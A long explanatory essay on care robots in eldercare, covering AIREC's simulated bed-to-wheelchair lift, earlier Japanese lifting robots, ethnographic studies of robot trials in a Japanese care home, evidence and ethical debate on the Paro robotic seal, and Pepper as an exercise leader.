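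With these additions, the program carried the simulated person in much the same way after every training run. It also worked for bodies weighing 11 to 33 kilograms and, in most cases, for heights from 115 to 180 centimetres. When the researchers pushed the simulated person's chest at random during training, with a force equal to the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms, the program learned to hold the body more tightly against the robot's torso.

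### The lift in the replica bedroom

The physical robot did not use this ability to react when it lifted the mannequin. The researchers recorded a successful movement in the simulation and replayed it on AIREC at a third of the speed. If the mannequin slipped, the robot carried on with the same movement.

The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall, made of PVC, and dressed in jeans and a jumper. The researchers loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to make the task simpler. They used a height-adjustable hospital bed and a standard wheelchair, and placed everything to match the simulated room. AIREC completed the transfer with the wheelchair in two different positions, but it failed on some attempts, even when it replayed a movement that had worked before. The paper does not give the number of successes or failures.

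An appendix describes what went wrong. In the simulation the wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so the program learned to push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. The researchers solved this by making the simulated chair bulkier than the real one, so that the robot kept clear of it. They had no direct solution for the robot's safety stops. AIREC halts when a joint reaches its limit, which often happened while it was lowering the mannequin into the seat. A real person would be left hanging in the robot's arms just above the wheelchair until somebody came.

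The researchers also had an expert try to steer the robot through the lift by remote control, using a puppet version of its body, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the operator could respond. This supports their decision to use a program to find a way to lift instead of copying the technique of human carers, who have to protect their own backs.

### What a trial with people would require

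AIREC's motors limit it to lifting about 35 kilograms, less than almost any adult weighs. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre in front of the robot would require about 375 newton metres of torque from each shoulder motor, but the motors are rated for only 220. The 375 figure appears to assume that each arm carries the person's whole weight plus its own 25 kilograms. If the arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need about 250, which still exceeds the rating. Stronger motors already exist, so the researchers regard this as an engineering problem.

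The researchers consider safety the more fundamental obstacle. With a neural network of this type, there is no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't cause a dangerous movement. They want methods to certify that the robot's movements stay within safe limits, touch sensors over its whole body, and joints that give way when they meet resistance. Ideally, seats would also be higher, because a robot reaching down to an ordinary wheelchair has to trade a secure grip against its balance.

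The researchers chose the paired points partly to make the lift more comfortable, but the reward has no term for pressure on the skin or pain in a stiff shoulder. Tests on a mannequin could not establish whether the chosen points made the lift more comfortable. A frail person could also be frightened, reach for the bed rail, or try to help at the wrong moment. Random pushes in a simulation prepare the program for some sudden movements, but not for a person who no longer wants to get up.

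### RIBA and Robear

Japanese robots lifted much heavier loads long before AIREC. In *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009), RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, announced RIBA, a robot it had developed with a rubber manufacturer. RIBA could carry a person of up to 61 kilograms from a bed to a wheelchair and back. In *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011), RIKEN introduced a successor that could lift 80 kilograms from a futon on the floor. RIKEN acknowledged that the first model's limitations had kept it off the market and reported that the manufacturer hoped to sell robots like the second "in the near future".

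The next model, Robear, had a bear's face and weighed 140 kilograms, 90 less than RIBA-II. Its joints yielded more easily under pressure, and it could extend its legs for balance during a lift and draw them in to pass through a doorway. RIKEN presented it on 23 February 2015 in *The strong robot with the gentle touch*. The centre that built it closed at the end of March, and RIKEN later added a note that it was no longer pursuing the project. Robear never got beyond the prototype stage, according to scilog, the magazine of the Austrian Science Fund.

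AIREC improved on these machines by needing no caregiver during the lift. Miller and colleagues explain that with the earlier robots, a caregiver did parts of the job, such as lifting the legs, and adjusted the movement to the person's height. Those robots followed a predefined path, and so did AIREC in the replica bedroom, although its path came from learning in simulation. The larger step would be to run the learned program live, with sensors, so that the robot could respond to the person in its arms.

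RIKEN's announcements also suggest that such projects can have little connection to actual care work. In 2011, RIKEN reported an average of 40 lifts a day from a floor-level futon into a wheelchair, and in 2015 it gave the same figure for lifts from a bed. These are different tasks, and a care home with beds has little use for a robot that can crouch to the floor. Neither announcement gives a source for the figure, which Ifeng repeated in its 2026 article on AIREC.

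### The Robot Care Project and "algorithmic care"

James Wright saw this distance from care work during his three months with the engineers who ran the Robot Care Project. He told Danely that the project was the world's biggest care robot project up to then and covered lifting aids, monitoring devices, communication robots, and aids for toileting and bathing.

In her review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Anne Allison describes the laboratory as silent and its work as abstract. The engineers derived categories of need from statistics on daily activities such as eating and washing, without consulting care workers. Wright found very little connection between the people running the project and those who would use the devices.

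Wright was surprised that the engineers did not necessarily share the government's grand visions of a robot society. They mostly wanted to get on with their own technical projects, which the national programme paid for. Marshall quotes one engineer from the book who did not know "whether robots are a practical solution". Marshall adds that by 2018 the national government had spent more than 300 million dollars, while the world market for nursing and care robots was worth 48 million and Japan's share of it 19 million.

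Wright calls the engineers' view of care "algorithmic care". It treats care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks done step by step, which reduces looking after a person to moving, feeding and cleaning a body. Since each task seems to need little skill, it looks like something a machine could do. This view leaves out whatever connects the tasks, including the relationship between carer and resident. It also leaves out the work that the machine creates, which Sakura's staff had experienced with Hug.

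AIREC's training fits the description almost literally, because it represents the person as five points to be moved from a bed to a chair. Carers who learn to use a hoist also break the lift into steps, and doing so is not in itself disrespectful. It matters more whether the person can help with the lift or refuse it. The German woman who had had a stroke could do either when she was lifted in the hoist, while the person in AIREC's simulation contributes only weight and disturbance.

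### Cleared floors and remote control

Giulia De Togni, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, has studied how engineers test and present such robots. In Asia Times, she describes a humanoid slowly lifting a mannequin from a bed in a Tokyo laboratory, but she does not name the robot. Its engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. In many of the tests she saw, engineers had cleared the floor, adjusted the lighting and stood ready to intervene. In some, they controlled the robot partly or entirely from a distance.

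De Togni tried remote control herself during earlier fieldwork, which she describes in *Staging the Robot* (2024). She wore sensor bracelets to move the arm of a bulky humanoid that its developers hoped would one day cook and fold clothes in people's homes. The developers told her to move slowly and stay at least two metres away, and they watched through a window from another room. One of them called the robot "clumsy and a bit unpredictable sometimes". An audience that does not know a person is controlling the robot's movements will credit it with abilities it does not have.

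This criticism applies only partly to AIREC. Nobody steered the robot during the lift, and Miller and colleagues report the replay, the wrapped limbs and the failed attempts. But they placed every object in the room where the recorded movement required it to be. In a care home bedroom, there are slippers on the floor and the wheelchair is not always in the same place.

De Togni interviewed 60 robotics engineers in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023. Most did not expect to see reliable and safe care robots in their lifetimes. Robot learning has advanced quickly since then, so some of them might answer differently today. Their limited contact with users may have changed less. When De Togni asked her Japanese contacts about workshops where future users help design a robot, several did not know what she meant, and one burst out laughing. The engineers did not hold such workshops because they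 were short of time, their superiors gave them no credit for such work, and they worried that a heavy robot might hurt a visitor. One head of a Japanese laboratory started from users' needs but knew no colleague who did the same. *Realign toolkit* (2026), by De Togni and others, still finds that researchers tend to involve the public late and selectively.

De Togni doesn't oppose lifting machines. She counts lifting, mobility aids and routine monitoring among the uses most likely to be accepted. Some of the family carers and care workers she spoke to welcomed help with lifting, unlike the staff at Sakura.

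### The developers' case for automation

Miller and colleagues write that "automating this burden does not dehumanise care", because it frees carers for social and emotional contact. They also point out that a person who relies entirely on human carers can move only when one of them is available. They quote Henry Evans, an American who lost his speech and the use of his limbs after a stroke and sees robots as the best hope of independence for people like him.

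The argument about waiting is the more persuasive of the two. A robot that a resident could call at six in the morning without disturbing anyone would give her functional independence in getting up and more control over her day. Neither Hug nor a hoist can do this. But the robot would have to work safely unattended. If someone has to stand beside it in case it stops halfway, the resident still has to wait for a person. She also has to be able to decide to get up and tell the robot, which many residents with severe dementia cannot do.

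Whether carers would have more time to keep residents company depends on their employer. Ifeng's article on AIREC raises the possibility that a home would use such robots to employ fewer carers, because the remaining human work is hard to defend in a budget once machines do the tasks that managers can count. At a home like Sakura, lifting a resident was also a chance to talk. If a robot does the lifting alone, the resident loses that conversation unless the carer comes back at another time to sit with them.

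For now, a care home that wants to protect its carers' backs has better options than AIREC. Resyone gets a person from bed to wheelchair without any lifting, and a hoist can carry far more than AIREC can. Miller and colleagues see humanoids as one option alongside such devices. They argue that engineers could build on the same sensors and control methods for many care tasks instead of starting again for each one, and that a mobile robot could go with a person to places a hoist cannot reach, including on board an aircraft.

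### A humanoid in a care home in 2026

One humanoid has already entered a Japanese care home, for much lighter duties. Since July 2026, Charm Care, which has more than 100 private homes, has been trying out cinnamon 1, a two-legged robot about 170 centimetres tall, in one of them. Its maker, the Tokyo start-up donut robotics, describes the trial in a press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

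The start-up says only one care-home function, patrolling, is complete. Next, it wants the robot to answer nurse calls by going to the resident who pressed the button and helping with the request. The start-up was only beginning to develop this in October 2026, and it concedes that the type of AI controlling the robot is at an early stage everywhere. The release does not mention lifting, washing or feeding anyone.

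The start-up says that residents who met the robot responded positively, but it does not report how many there were, what they did with the robot or what the staff thought of it. Both companies have a financial interest in a good result, since Charm Care is buying 300 million yen of shares in donut robotics.

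## The Paro robotic seal in dementia care

Paro is a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, made for people to hold, stroke and talk to. It does no physical work, so it avoids the strength and safety problems that keep AIREC in the laboratory. Care homes have used it since the 2000s, and it was one of the three robots that Sakura tried. Researchers have studied it more than any other robotic pet, mostly with people who have dementia.

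### How Paro works, and the claims for it

Takanori Shibata, a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), began developing Paro in 1993 as a substitute for the animals that visit hospitals and care homes. Live animals need looking after, and some residents dislike or fear them. Shibata's team chose a seal because few people know seals well enough to expect much of one, according to *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care* (Koh, Toomey and colleagues, 2022).

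Paro has sensors in its whiskers and body that register touch, light, sound, posture and temperature, and its software can learn names and actions (*Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"*, Japan Spotlight, 2007). *Social robots in advanced dementia* (Valenti Soler, Aguera-Ortiz and colleagues, 2015) describes how Paro opens and closes its large black eyes, moves its neck, front flippers and tail, and gives short squeals. The robot weighs 2.7 kilograms and cannot move forward. It doesn't speak, unlike the talking companion devices that some older people now have at home.

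According to AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, Paro recoils if a child with a developmental disorder hits it, but not if a person with dementia does, because seeing the seal upset might upset them too.

A Paro cost 400,000 yen in Japan and about 5,000 euros in Europe, according to the Taipei Times (2018). A more recent estimate for Canada is 6,000 US dollars.

AIST, which developed Paro, lists reports of less depression, anxiety and pain, more stable blood pressure, and less wandering, violence and verbal abuse among people with dementia. It also says that a trial with 60 patients in Texas showed a 30 percent reduction in medicines. *An Appealing Therapeutic Robot for Eldercare* (2014), an article in the government magazine *Highlighting Japan*, presented Paro as one solution to the rising cost of eldercare. The city of Okayama has used long-term care insurance to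 rent out Paro to people who receive care at home, partly in the hope that they could live there independently for longer, but AIST gives no results on whether they did.

### The Australian trial

In most early studies, somebody sat with the residents and encouraged them to play with Paro, so any benefit might have come from that person's company. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested the robot by itself. They recruited 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in nine homes got Paro, residents in ten got a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and residents in the other nine got their usual care.

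Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave the resident the seal with a fixed introduction, left them alone with it and came back fifteen minutes later. The residents were about 85 years old on average and scored around 7 out of 30 on a test of cognitive ability, so many had severe dementia.

The researchers filmed each resident on five days and coded how long she looked at the seal, talked to it, showed pleasure or anger, or was agitated. They subtracted the times recorded in the 15 minutes before the session from those recorded in the 15 minutes with the seal. Each coder worked on only one of the three groups, so the coders did not know what the other groups received. This also meant that one generous coder could have raised a whole group's scores, although agreement between coders was very high. Care staff rated agitation over the previous two weeks on a questionnaire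 with a range from 14 to 70.

The table gives the main published differences. The number *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much residents vary. The researchers call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.6 medium and 0.8 large. "No clear difference" means that chance could easily explain the gap.

| Outcome | Paro against switched-off Paro | Paro against usual care | Switched-off Paro against usual care |
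|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.1 points more (*d* = 0.61) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking | 3.6 points more (*d* = 0.29) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 1.1 points more (*d* = 0.20) | No clear difference |
| Blank expression | No clear difference | 3.1 points less (*d* = 0.18) | 3.6 points less (*d* = 0.20) |
| Agitation on film | No clear difference | 3.3 points less (*d* = 0.12) | No clear difference |
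| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These figures understate Paro's effect in week ten. Each difference on film matches the average of the gaps at week ten and in the first recordings, and for mood and agitation the first recordings were made before anyone had a seal. At week ten alone, residents with Paro scored 2.2 points higher than those in usual care for pleasure (*d* = 0.35) and 6.1 points lower for agitation (*d* = 0.31). If the points are percentages of the fifteen minutes, as their size suggests, a resident with Paro showed pleasure for about twenty seconds more and agitation for nearly a minute less.

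The trial included a switched-off seal to test how much of Paro's effect depends on the electronics. The moving, squealing seal clearly held residents' attention better than the switched-off one, but it did not make them measurably happier or calmer. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home short of money could use a soft toy instead, which is sensible given the difference in price. But the trial did not establish that the toy works. On pleasure and agitation, the switched-off seal fell between Paro and usual care and was not measurably different from either. Its only advantage over usual care was that residents spent less time with a blank expression, and that difference was just as large in the first recordings, before anyone had a toy.

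The staff ratings are weak evidence of whether Paro reduces agitation. Many carers did not fill in the questionnaire, and changes after ten weeks are available for only 209 of the 415 residents. Ratings from the same home were also correlated, at 0.068. By the formula for grouped samples, even a full set would have given only about as much information as ratings of 214 unrelated residents. At week ten, carers rated the Paro group 3.9 points less agitated than the usual-care group, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.3 points less to 0.5 points more.

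Part of Paro's appeal was its novelty. Compared with usual care, its effect on pleasure was nearly large in the first week (*d* = 0.78) but less than half that size by the tenth. Paro clearly gave more pleasure than the switched-off seal only in the first week. Five weeks after the sessions ended, no benefit remained.

Paro also made some residents angry. In weeks one and five, the Paro group showed slightly more anger than the usual-care group. The films showed that a few people accounted for most of it. They were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or somebody took it away.

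### Other trials and reviews

Koh and colleagues summarise three 2019 reviews of robotic pets, which mostly covered Paro in long-term care. One found a statistically significant reduction in the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia. Another found reductions in agitation, anxiety, loneliness and medication use, but none was statistically significant. The third found no significant reduction in agitation, though interviews and observations in its studies suggested that residents were livelier and had more social contact.

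Two reviews from 2023 are somewhat more favourable. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* lists seven studies in which Paro had a significant positive effect on well-being, including three on quality of life and two on loneliness. Another thirteen examined whether it reduced problems such as anxiety, and two of these found that it lowered the need for medication. These counts should be read with caution because they weight small and large studies equally, and researchers are more likely to publish successes. The Australian researchers had also planned to examine psychotropic drugs, but their 2017 article reports no result on them.

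*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a scoping review, is more useful for deciding who should get Paro. In a ten-week programme with three sessions a week, residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more than the others. The researchers advised homes to offer Paro only to people with low to moderate agitation, yet it is promoted as a way to calm people who are violent or shout. In another study, where trained nurses led group sessions, residents with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. The nurses' involvement may explain the better result.

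### Ito and Paro at Sakura

A resident with dementia, whom James Wright calls Ito, became very attached to Paro during the six-week trial at Sakura. Ito, who was fond of animals, spent much of her time with the seal and talked less to other people. She wanted to eat with it and took it back to her room to be alone with it. Hundt retells her story from Wright's book.

The staff disagreed about what this meant. Some thought Paro was "really good for Ito" and stimulated her. Others felt "distaste and unease", and worried that the robot was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her room and her own world.

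Hundt argues that neither the staff nor Wright sufficiently considered Ito's point of view. A care home is noisy and crowded, and Paro may have given Ito an acceptable reason to leave the sitting room and some relief from too much company. If so, taking it away and pressing her to socialise would have reduced her control over her own day. Hundt admits this is speculation, but so was the staff's idea that Paro was speeding up her decline. Six weeks was too short to tell worsening dementia from an ordinary bad spell. To find out whether Ito was withdrawing because of the robot, staff would have needed to know how she spent her time before it came and whether she returned to the sitting room after it left.

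Monitoring attachments like this is also a new task for staff. Wright notes that reactions to Paro like those at Sakura do not seem unusual among people with advanced dementia. He cites a case described by the Danish researcher Cathrine Hasse, in which carers reorganised their routines because they had to observe residents more carefully.

Sakura's director decided that none of the three robots saved enough of his staff's time, according to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*. It is hard to see how Paro could have done so, since its role as a pet did not replace any of the carers' existing tasks.

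### Staff work in a Canadian care home

*Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what Paro requires of carers. Ten residents of a dementia unit in British Columbia met as a group twice a week for four weeks in early 2025. Each session took about 40 minutes, and each resident had the seal for five to ten minutes while the others watched. The researchers then showed short clips to ten staff members and asked under what conditions they could use Paro in their normal work. In video-reflexive ethnography, carers watch scenes from their own unit and discuss what usually goes unnoticed.

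Seven of the ten residents regularly held, stroked or talked to Paro. The other three preferred to watch. One of them, Patrick, tried it once, then said he just wanted to see others with it, which made him happy. Another resident, Ashley, turned down tea, formerly one of her favourite times of day, to stay with the seal. Unlike some of Ito's carers, the staff in Canada took this as a good sign and wondered whether Paro could distract her from pain. They also noticed residents talking to each other, which was rare on the unit.

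The carers saw that much of this depended on somebody putting the seal within reach, guiding a resident's hand to the fur, commenting on its noises and making sure everyone got a turn. Seven of the residents used wheelchairs, and Paro was too heavy or too wide for some of them to hold on their laps without help. Staff also expected to have to watch for residents trying to feed Paro, as they had with another robotic animal. Before and after a session, somebody would have to charge the robot, wipe it with disinfectant, clean residents' hands and put it away. One carer expected that without active help from staff, Paro would end up "sitting in the corner of the room".

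Two sessions a week take 80 minutes of one carer's time, or eight minutes per resident, not counting cleaning and charging. That is little compared with the hours spent on transfers, but ordinary use would take more staff time because the researchers helped run these sessions. The unit's manager wanted something that would keep residents occupied and free staff for other work, and thought a robot that needed constant supervision would probably fail. Some of her colleagues thought the resulting contact might be worth the extra time.

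Residents in the Australian study were left alone with Paro and benefited slightly, but the effect wore off. Residents in the Canadian study had people around to keep the interaction going and seemed to get more out of it. However, that study followed only ten residents for four weeks and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the benefit was due to the seal. Spending 40 minutes with a carer and a photograph album or a cat might have helped as much. Moyle and colleagues recommend using Paro when staff are unavoidably busy elsewhere, and never as a replacement for their time, but the Canadian carers doubted that it was safe to leave it with a resident then.

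### Cheaper and softer robotic pets

The Canadian unit already had dolls and robotic cats with a simulated heartbeat. Staff said these cost a couple of hundred dollars and that residents liked them just as much. The manager added that, unlike Paro, they moulded to the body. She concluded that the unit did not really need a high-functioning robot.

Irish nursing homes have come to similar conclusions. Koh and colleagues interviewed 22 managers and health workers from eight homes, and nearly all thought Paro was too expensive for them. Three of the homes had bought robotic cats or dogs from the cheaper Joy for All range, though one threw its cat away during the Covid-19 pandemic because it could not clean the fur properly. Interviewees considered a cat more relevant to residents' lives than a seal, and doubted that they needed Paro's more advanced abilities, such as voice recognition, which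 might not work in a noisy sitting room. Most were judging both the seal and the cat from a five-minute video, because 15 of the 22 had never used a robotic pet. Only one had used Paro, in a trial about ten years earlier.

Japanese manufacturers have also put more emphasis on touch. *Haptic Creatures* (Katsuno and White, 2022) describes Qoobo, a headless cushion that wags its tail when stroked, and LOVOT, whose skin is as warm as a newborn baby's. Such products address the Canadian complaint that Paro lacks warmth, but they are consumer goods that people usually choose for themselves.

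### Paro in Denmark and Japan

When Shawn Bender met Paro's inventor, Shibata, in 2009 and asked where he could see people using the robot, Shibata recommended Denmark. He told Bender that only a few Japanese nursing homes used Paro regularly and that most of the Paros sold in Japan had gone to individuals who kept them as electronic pets. In the introduction to *Feeling Machines*, Bender describes a pilot project that a nurse in Copenhagen led with dementia patients. After it succeeded, the Danish government ordered about a hundred seals for nursing homes.

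Bender followed this advice and did fieldwork in Denmark and Germany between 2012 and 2017, and for several periods in Japan. In Germany he studied the HAL walking suit, so the comparison for Paro is mainly between Denmark and Japan. Danish carers and therapists received a licence after a one-day course in using Paro. AIST, which developed the course with the Danish Technological Institute, itself says that Paro needs a professional handler to be fully effective. This need for a handler fits the Canadian results better than the idea of a robot that relieves staff.

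Bender writes that the carers he met valued Paro partly because it made it easier to communicate with a resident, change her, help her shower or get her to eat. He regards this as good for both carers and residents, and a calm shower is certainly better than a struggle. But a resident who pushes a carer's hand away may be refusing the shower, and putting the seal on her lap may stop her resisting without anyone finding out why she refused. Whether Paro increases or reduces her control depends on whether the carer would still stop if she objected.

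According to AIST, 80 percent of Danish local governments had introduced Paro in their institutions. In Japan, 2.8 percent of nursing homes used any kind of communication robot in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a municipality with many homes is counted even if only one of them has a Paro, but the gap is large enough to support what Shibata told Bender.

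### The belief that Japanese people love robots

Newspapers often attribute Japan's use of care robots to a national fondness for robots. The Taipei Times, for example, reported that robots in care might jar in the West, but that many Japanese view robots positively because popular media show them as friendly and helpful. If such attitudes determined adoption, Japanese care homes should have adopted Paro sooner than Danish ones.

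In *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines*, an interview with Nick Seaver, Bender says that higher adoption elsewhere is a problem for this belief. Whether an insurance system helped pay for a technology was one of the strongest influences on whether a place adopted it, which he found "somewhat deflating as an anthropologist". AIST's account of other countries supports this. Singapore, for instance, combined two government funds to subsidise up to the full price of a Paro. In his review of Bender's book, Naonori Kodate adds that the Japanese welfare state has always left more to families and communities than the Danish one has.

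Bender also questions the idea that Japan turned to robots because its people prefer them to foreign carers. In Denmark, immigrant carers work alongside Paro, so a country can use both.

Uptake is a poor measure of affection, though. A Danish council that orders seals for its nursing homes is deciding how to handle budgets and dementia care, and its residents may feel nothing for robots. A Japanese pensioner who spends 400,000 yen of her own money on a Paro probably does like it. The comparison therefore shows that care homes' use of robots has had little to do with whether people like them, not that Japanese people are indifferent to robots.

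Wright cites surveys in which Japanese people are about as enthusiastic about robots as people in other developed countries, and research that also found anxiety about robots' future use. Katsuno and White call Japanese relationships with robots "far more conflicted and complex" than the image of happy coexistence suggests. Manufacturers in Japan complain that customers gain and lose interest easily. Residents in Queensland also lost some of their initial pleasure in Paro, so the pattern is not unique to Japan.

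### The objection that Paro deceives people

The best-known ethical objection to robotic pets in dementia care is that they work by deception. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that it is unethical to replace real social contact with an imitation. In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed deception, loss of human contact and the treatment of old people as children among the risks of robot care, though they thought the benefits could sometimes outweigh them.

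Applied to Paro, the argument has three premises. The first is that Paro comforts a resident because she believes it is alive or fond of her. The second is that this belief is false. The third is that the people who give her the robot know this and benefit from her mistake, while her dementia keeps her from discovering it. If all three are true, her carers are using a falsehood to manage her, even if she enjoys the robot.

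One reply is that people can enjoy a pretence without believing it, as they do at the theatre. In *Social Robots in Elder Care*, Aronsson (2020) argues that social robots in Japanese eldercare are not "necessarily psychologically deceptive" and create new kinds of relationships. Katsuno and White quote the philosopher Steven Shaviro, who similarly argues that a consumer who treats goods as living beings is not deluded. This reply is convincing for a healthy adult who has bought a robot cushion. It also applies to Patrick, who liked to watch other people play with the seal and did not need to believe anything about it.

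It is less convincing for the Canadian residents who tried to feed a robotic animal, unless they were playing. Ashley called Paro "very gentle and kind", but people talk about teddy bears and old cars in the same way, so we can't tell from her words what she believed. A person with severe dementia may not have a stable belief about the seal, and may treat it as a toy one hour and a baby the next.

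The Queensland result with the switched-off seal slightly weakens the first premise. If comfort depended on believing that Paro responds with affection, the moving seal should have been much more comforting than the still one. The researchers found no such difference, except that the moving seal gave more pleasure in the first week. Much of the effect may come from softness, weight and having something to hold, all of which are real. The result is not conclusive, because a resident can also mistake a still toy for a living animal.

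Some of the deception comes from carers. Canadian staff said things like "He likes you" to keep residents engaged. They meant it kindly, but it is false, and a resident with dementia cannot check it. A carer could instead say that the seal moves when you stroke it, which is true and may engage residents just as well. A home that worries about deception can change what its staff say much more easily than it can redesign a robot.

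Another reply is that, although some residents are mistaken, comfort is good in itself, especially for a person who can no longer make use of the truth. Moyle and colleagues observed that before the sessions residents engaged little with anything and were mostly sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly. Many of them would not have spent the hour in conversation if Paro had not been there. Canadian staff said the seal gave residents, who are always being looked after, a chance to care for something themselves, which also partly answers the worry about treating them as children.

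Twenty extra seconds of pleasure in a quarter of an hour would be too little comfort to excuse a serious deception, and a cheaper toy might provide it with less pretence. But that figure is an average, and people like Ito and Ashley clearly got much more out of Paro. For them, the Sparrows' concern about lost human contact is more serious than the concern about deception. Whether residents lose that contact depends on how the home uses the robot. In Canada, Paro brought residents into a group, while at Sakura, Ito took it to her room.

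The third reply is that people with dementia can show whether they consent by reaching for the seal or pushing it away, and that carers can act on this. In the Australian and Canadian studies, relatives signed for residents who could not give informed consent, but the researchers also asked the residents at every session. Ohno and colleagues asked again whenever Paro moved to the next person, and took it away at any sign of discomfort.

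Treating residents' behaviour as consent or refusal protects them from having a robot forced on them. It does not answer the objection that Paro deceives residents, because a person who agrees to hold a seal has not agreed to be misled about what it is. It also commits carers to more than they may expect, because if reaching for Paro counts as consent, then holding on to it when the session ends, or getting angry when somebody takes it away, must count as a wish to keep it. A home with one seal and ten residents will have to overrule such wishes several times in an afternoon.

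## The Pepper humanoid as exercise leader

Pepper, the third robot that Sakura tried, is a white humanoid about 120 centimetres tall that Japanese care homes have used mainly to lead group exercise. Unlike Paro, which occupies one resident at a time, Pepper performs for a whole room. If it could run a recreation session by itself, the carer who usually leads the session could do something else. At Sakura, however, a carer ended up standing beside Pepper and doing the exercises too.

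### Scripted talk and packaged exercise

The French company Aldebaran designed Pepper for the Japanese market, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank bought Aldebaran in 2013, according to Wright. Pepper has agile arms, a touchscreen on its chest and a wheeled base instead of legs. One of its main selling points was recognising people's emotions from their faces. In an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us (*Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*), Wright says businesses almost never used this function because teaching the robot to read emotions took so much work.

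Pepper's conversation was scripted. The World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) reported that about 500 Japanese care homes used it for games, exercise and simple talk. A SoftBank manager acknowledged in the article that some care workers found it difficult to set up. They wanted it to respond to voice commands and move around on its own, and SoftBank hoped to add both that year.

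Such robots have trouble making out older people's speech. Palro, a small humanoid from Fujisoft, also leads exercise and sometimes breaks up the routine with a quiz, according to Telecare Aware's *Can robots make up for Japan’s care home shortfall* (2017). ILC-Japan's *News on Aging* says that when someone mumbles their name, Palro should apologise for its poor listening and carry on without the name, because asking repeatedly might make the person lose confidence in how they speak.

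An exercise routine avoids the problem because the robot only has to perform. Software companies sold ready-made routines for Pepper. Wright describes "Rexercise", short for recreational exercise, which Fubright Communications based on a routine by the head of a leisure research centre. Another company, Xing, made a 40-minute programme of movement, watching and play, which occupational therapists used in a hospital unit (*Encounter of Pepper-CPGE for the elderly and patients with schizophrenia*).

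### A recreation session at Sakura

Sakura already had afternoon recreation sessions, frequent karaoke, weekly music therapy, and visits from a volunteer chorus. When carers led an activity themselves, they talked with the residents throughout, which Wright regards as skilled work.

Before residents could exercise with Pepper, carers had to fetch the robot, start it up and wheel it to the front of a large room. It needed a Wi-Fi connection, which the home barely had, and it sometimes broke down. Carers also had to explain to the residents every day what Pepper was, presumably because many residents with dementia did not remember it from the day before.

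Pepper announced the exercises, played music and demonstrated movements of the arms and upper body, which people in wheelchairs could also do. But most residents did not join in when carers left the demonstration to the robot. It was too short for people at the back to see properly, and many could not make out its high-pitched, childlike voice. Hearing loss in old age usually affects high pitches first, so such a voice is a poor choice for this audience.

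To solve this, one of the carers stood next to Pepper, copied its movements and repeated what it said. The residents then had a full-sized person to follow, with a voice they knew. Afterwards, the carers had to put the robot away. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective* quotes Wright's summary of the experience with all three machines: "The care robots themselves required care".

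Residents were interested in Pepper, and the carers enjoyed having it there. Sakura's manager was especially keen. He had dismissed Kabochan, a talking doll shaped like a little boy, as "not a real robot", but Pepper looked like one. He wanted it to impress residents and staff by singing the national anthem or local songs, but they could not choose what the trial model sang.

### Wright's argument about deskilling

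Wright concludes that Pepper took over the sociable part of the job and left the carer with the manual part. She had previously led the session by talking to people and responding to them, but now she imitated the robot. He sees the same pattern with Hug and Paro. He told Danely that staff ended up "caring" for the robots instead of the residents, because moving, cleaning, storing and updating the robots took up some of the time for conversation. Carers at Sakura often ran along corridors to answer calls, so losing even a few minutes an hour made a difference.

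Wright also argues, more speculatively, that robots could lower carers' pay. The long-term care insurance system has a limited budget, and robots are expensive. If they make care work less skilled without replacing carers, a care system that buys many of them will have to spend less on wages. He thinks robots of this kind could work on a large scale only in much bigger homes with lower-paid staff, some of whom might be migrants who speak little Japanese. Japanese carers told him that foreign colleagues could not be fully accepted because they did not know the traditional songs. A robot could perform the songs and speak Japanese to residents.

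Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) supports the observation about copying. It describes a visit, years later, to a Tokyo care home where Pepper led an exercise class while a human handler did the same movements right beside it. As long as the handler is necessary, the home saves no staff time, because a session takes one person with or without the robot, and the robot also has to be set up and stored.

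The claim that the carer's job has to become less skilled is more doubtful. If residents could follow the robot without her, she could walk around the room, help someone with a stiff shoulder raise her arm, and chat with people who had lost interest. That might take more skill than demonstrating exercises from the front. Sakura's six-week trial did not reach the stage where carers could work this way, and with a single robot on loan, it could not test the effects on wages or the size of care homes.

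### Residents who liked Pepper and Palro

The most favourable reports come largely from the Shintomi nursing home in central Tokyo. RNZ's *Japan turns to robot care as population ages* (2017) describes residents singing along, tapping their feet and swaying while Pepper led an action song. One man shooed the reporter aside because she was blocking his view. A year later, Kazuko Yamada, an 84-year-old resident, told a reporter after an exercise session that "these robots are wonderful" and could give people who live alone somebody to talk to.

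Shintomi is an unusual home. It had 20 different models of robot, the government hoped other homes would follow its example, and more than 100 foreign groups visited it within a year. With so many visitors, it had good reason to keep its robots running. But its chief executive, Kimiya Ishikawa, said in 2018 that the robots had not reduced personnel costs or working hours, though he credited them with improving the morale of staff and residents.

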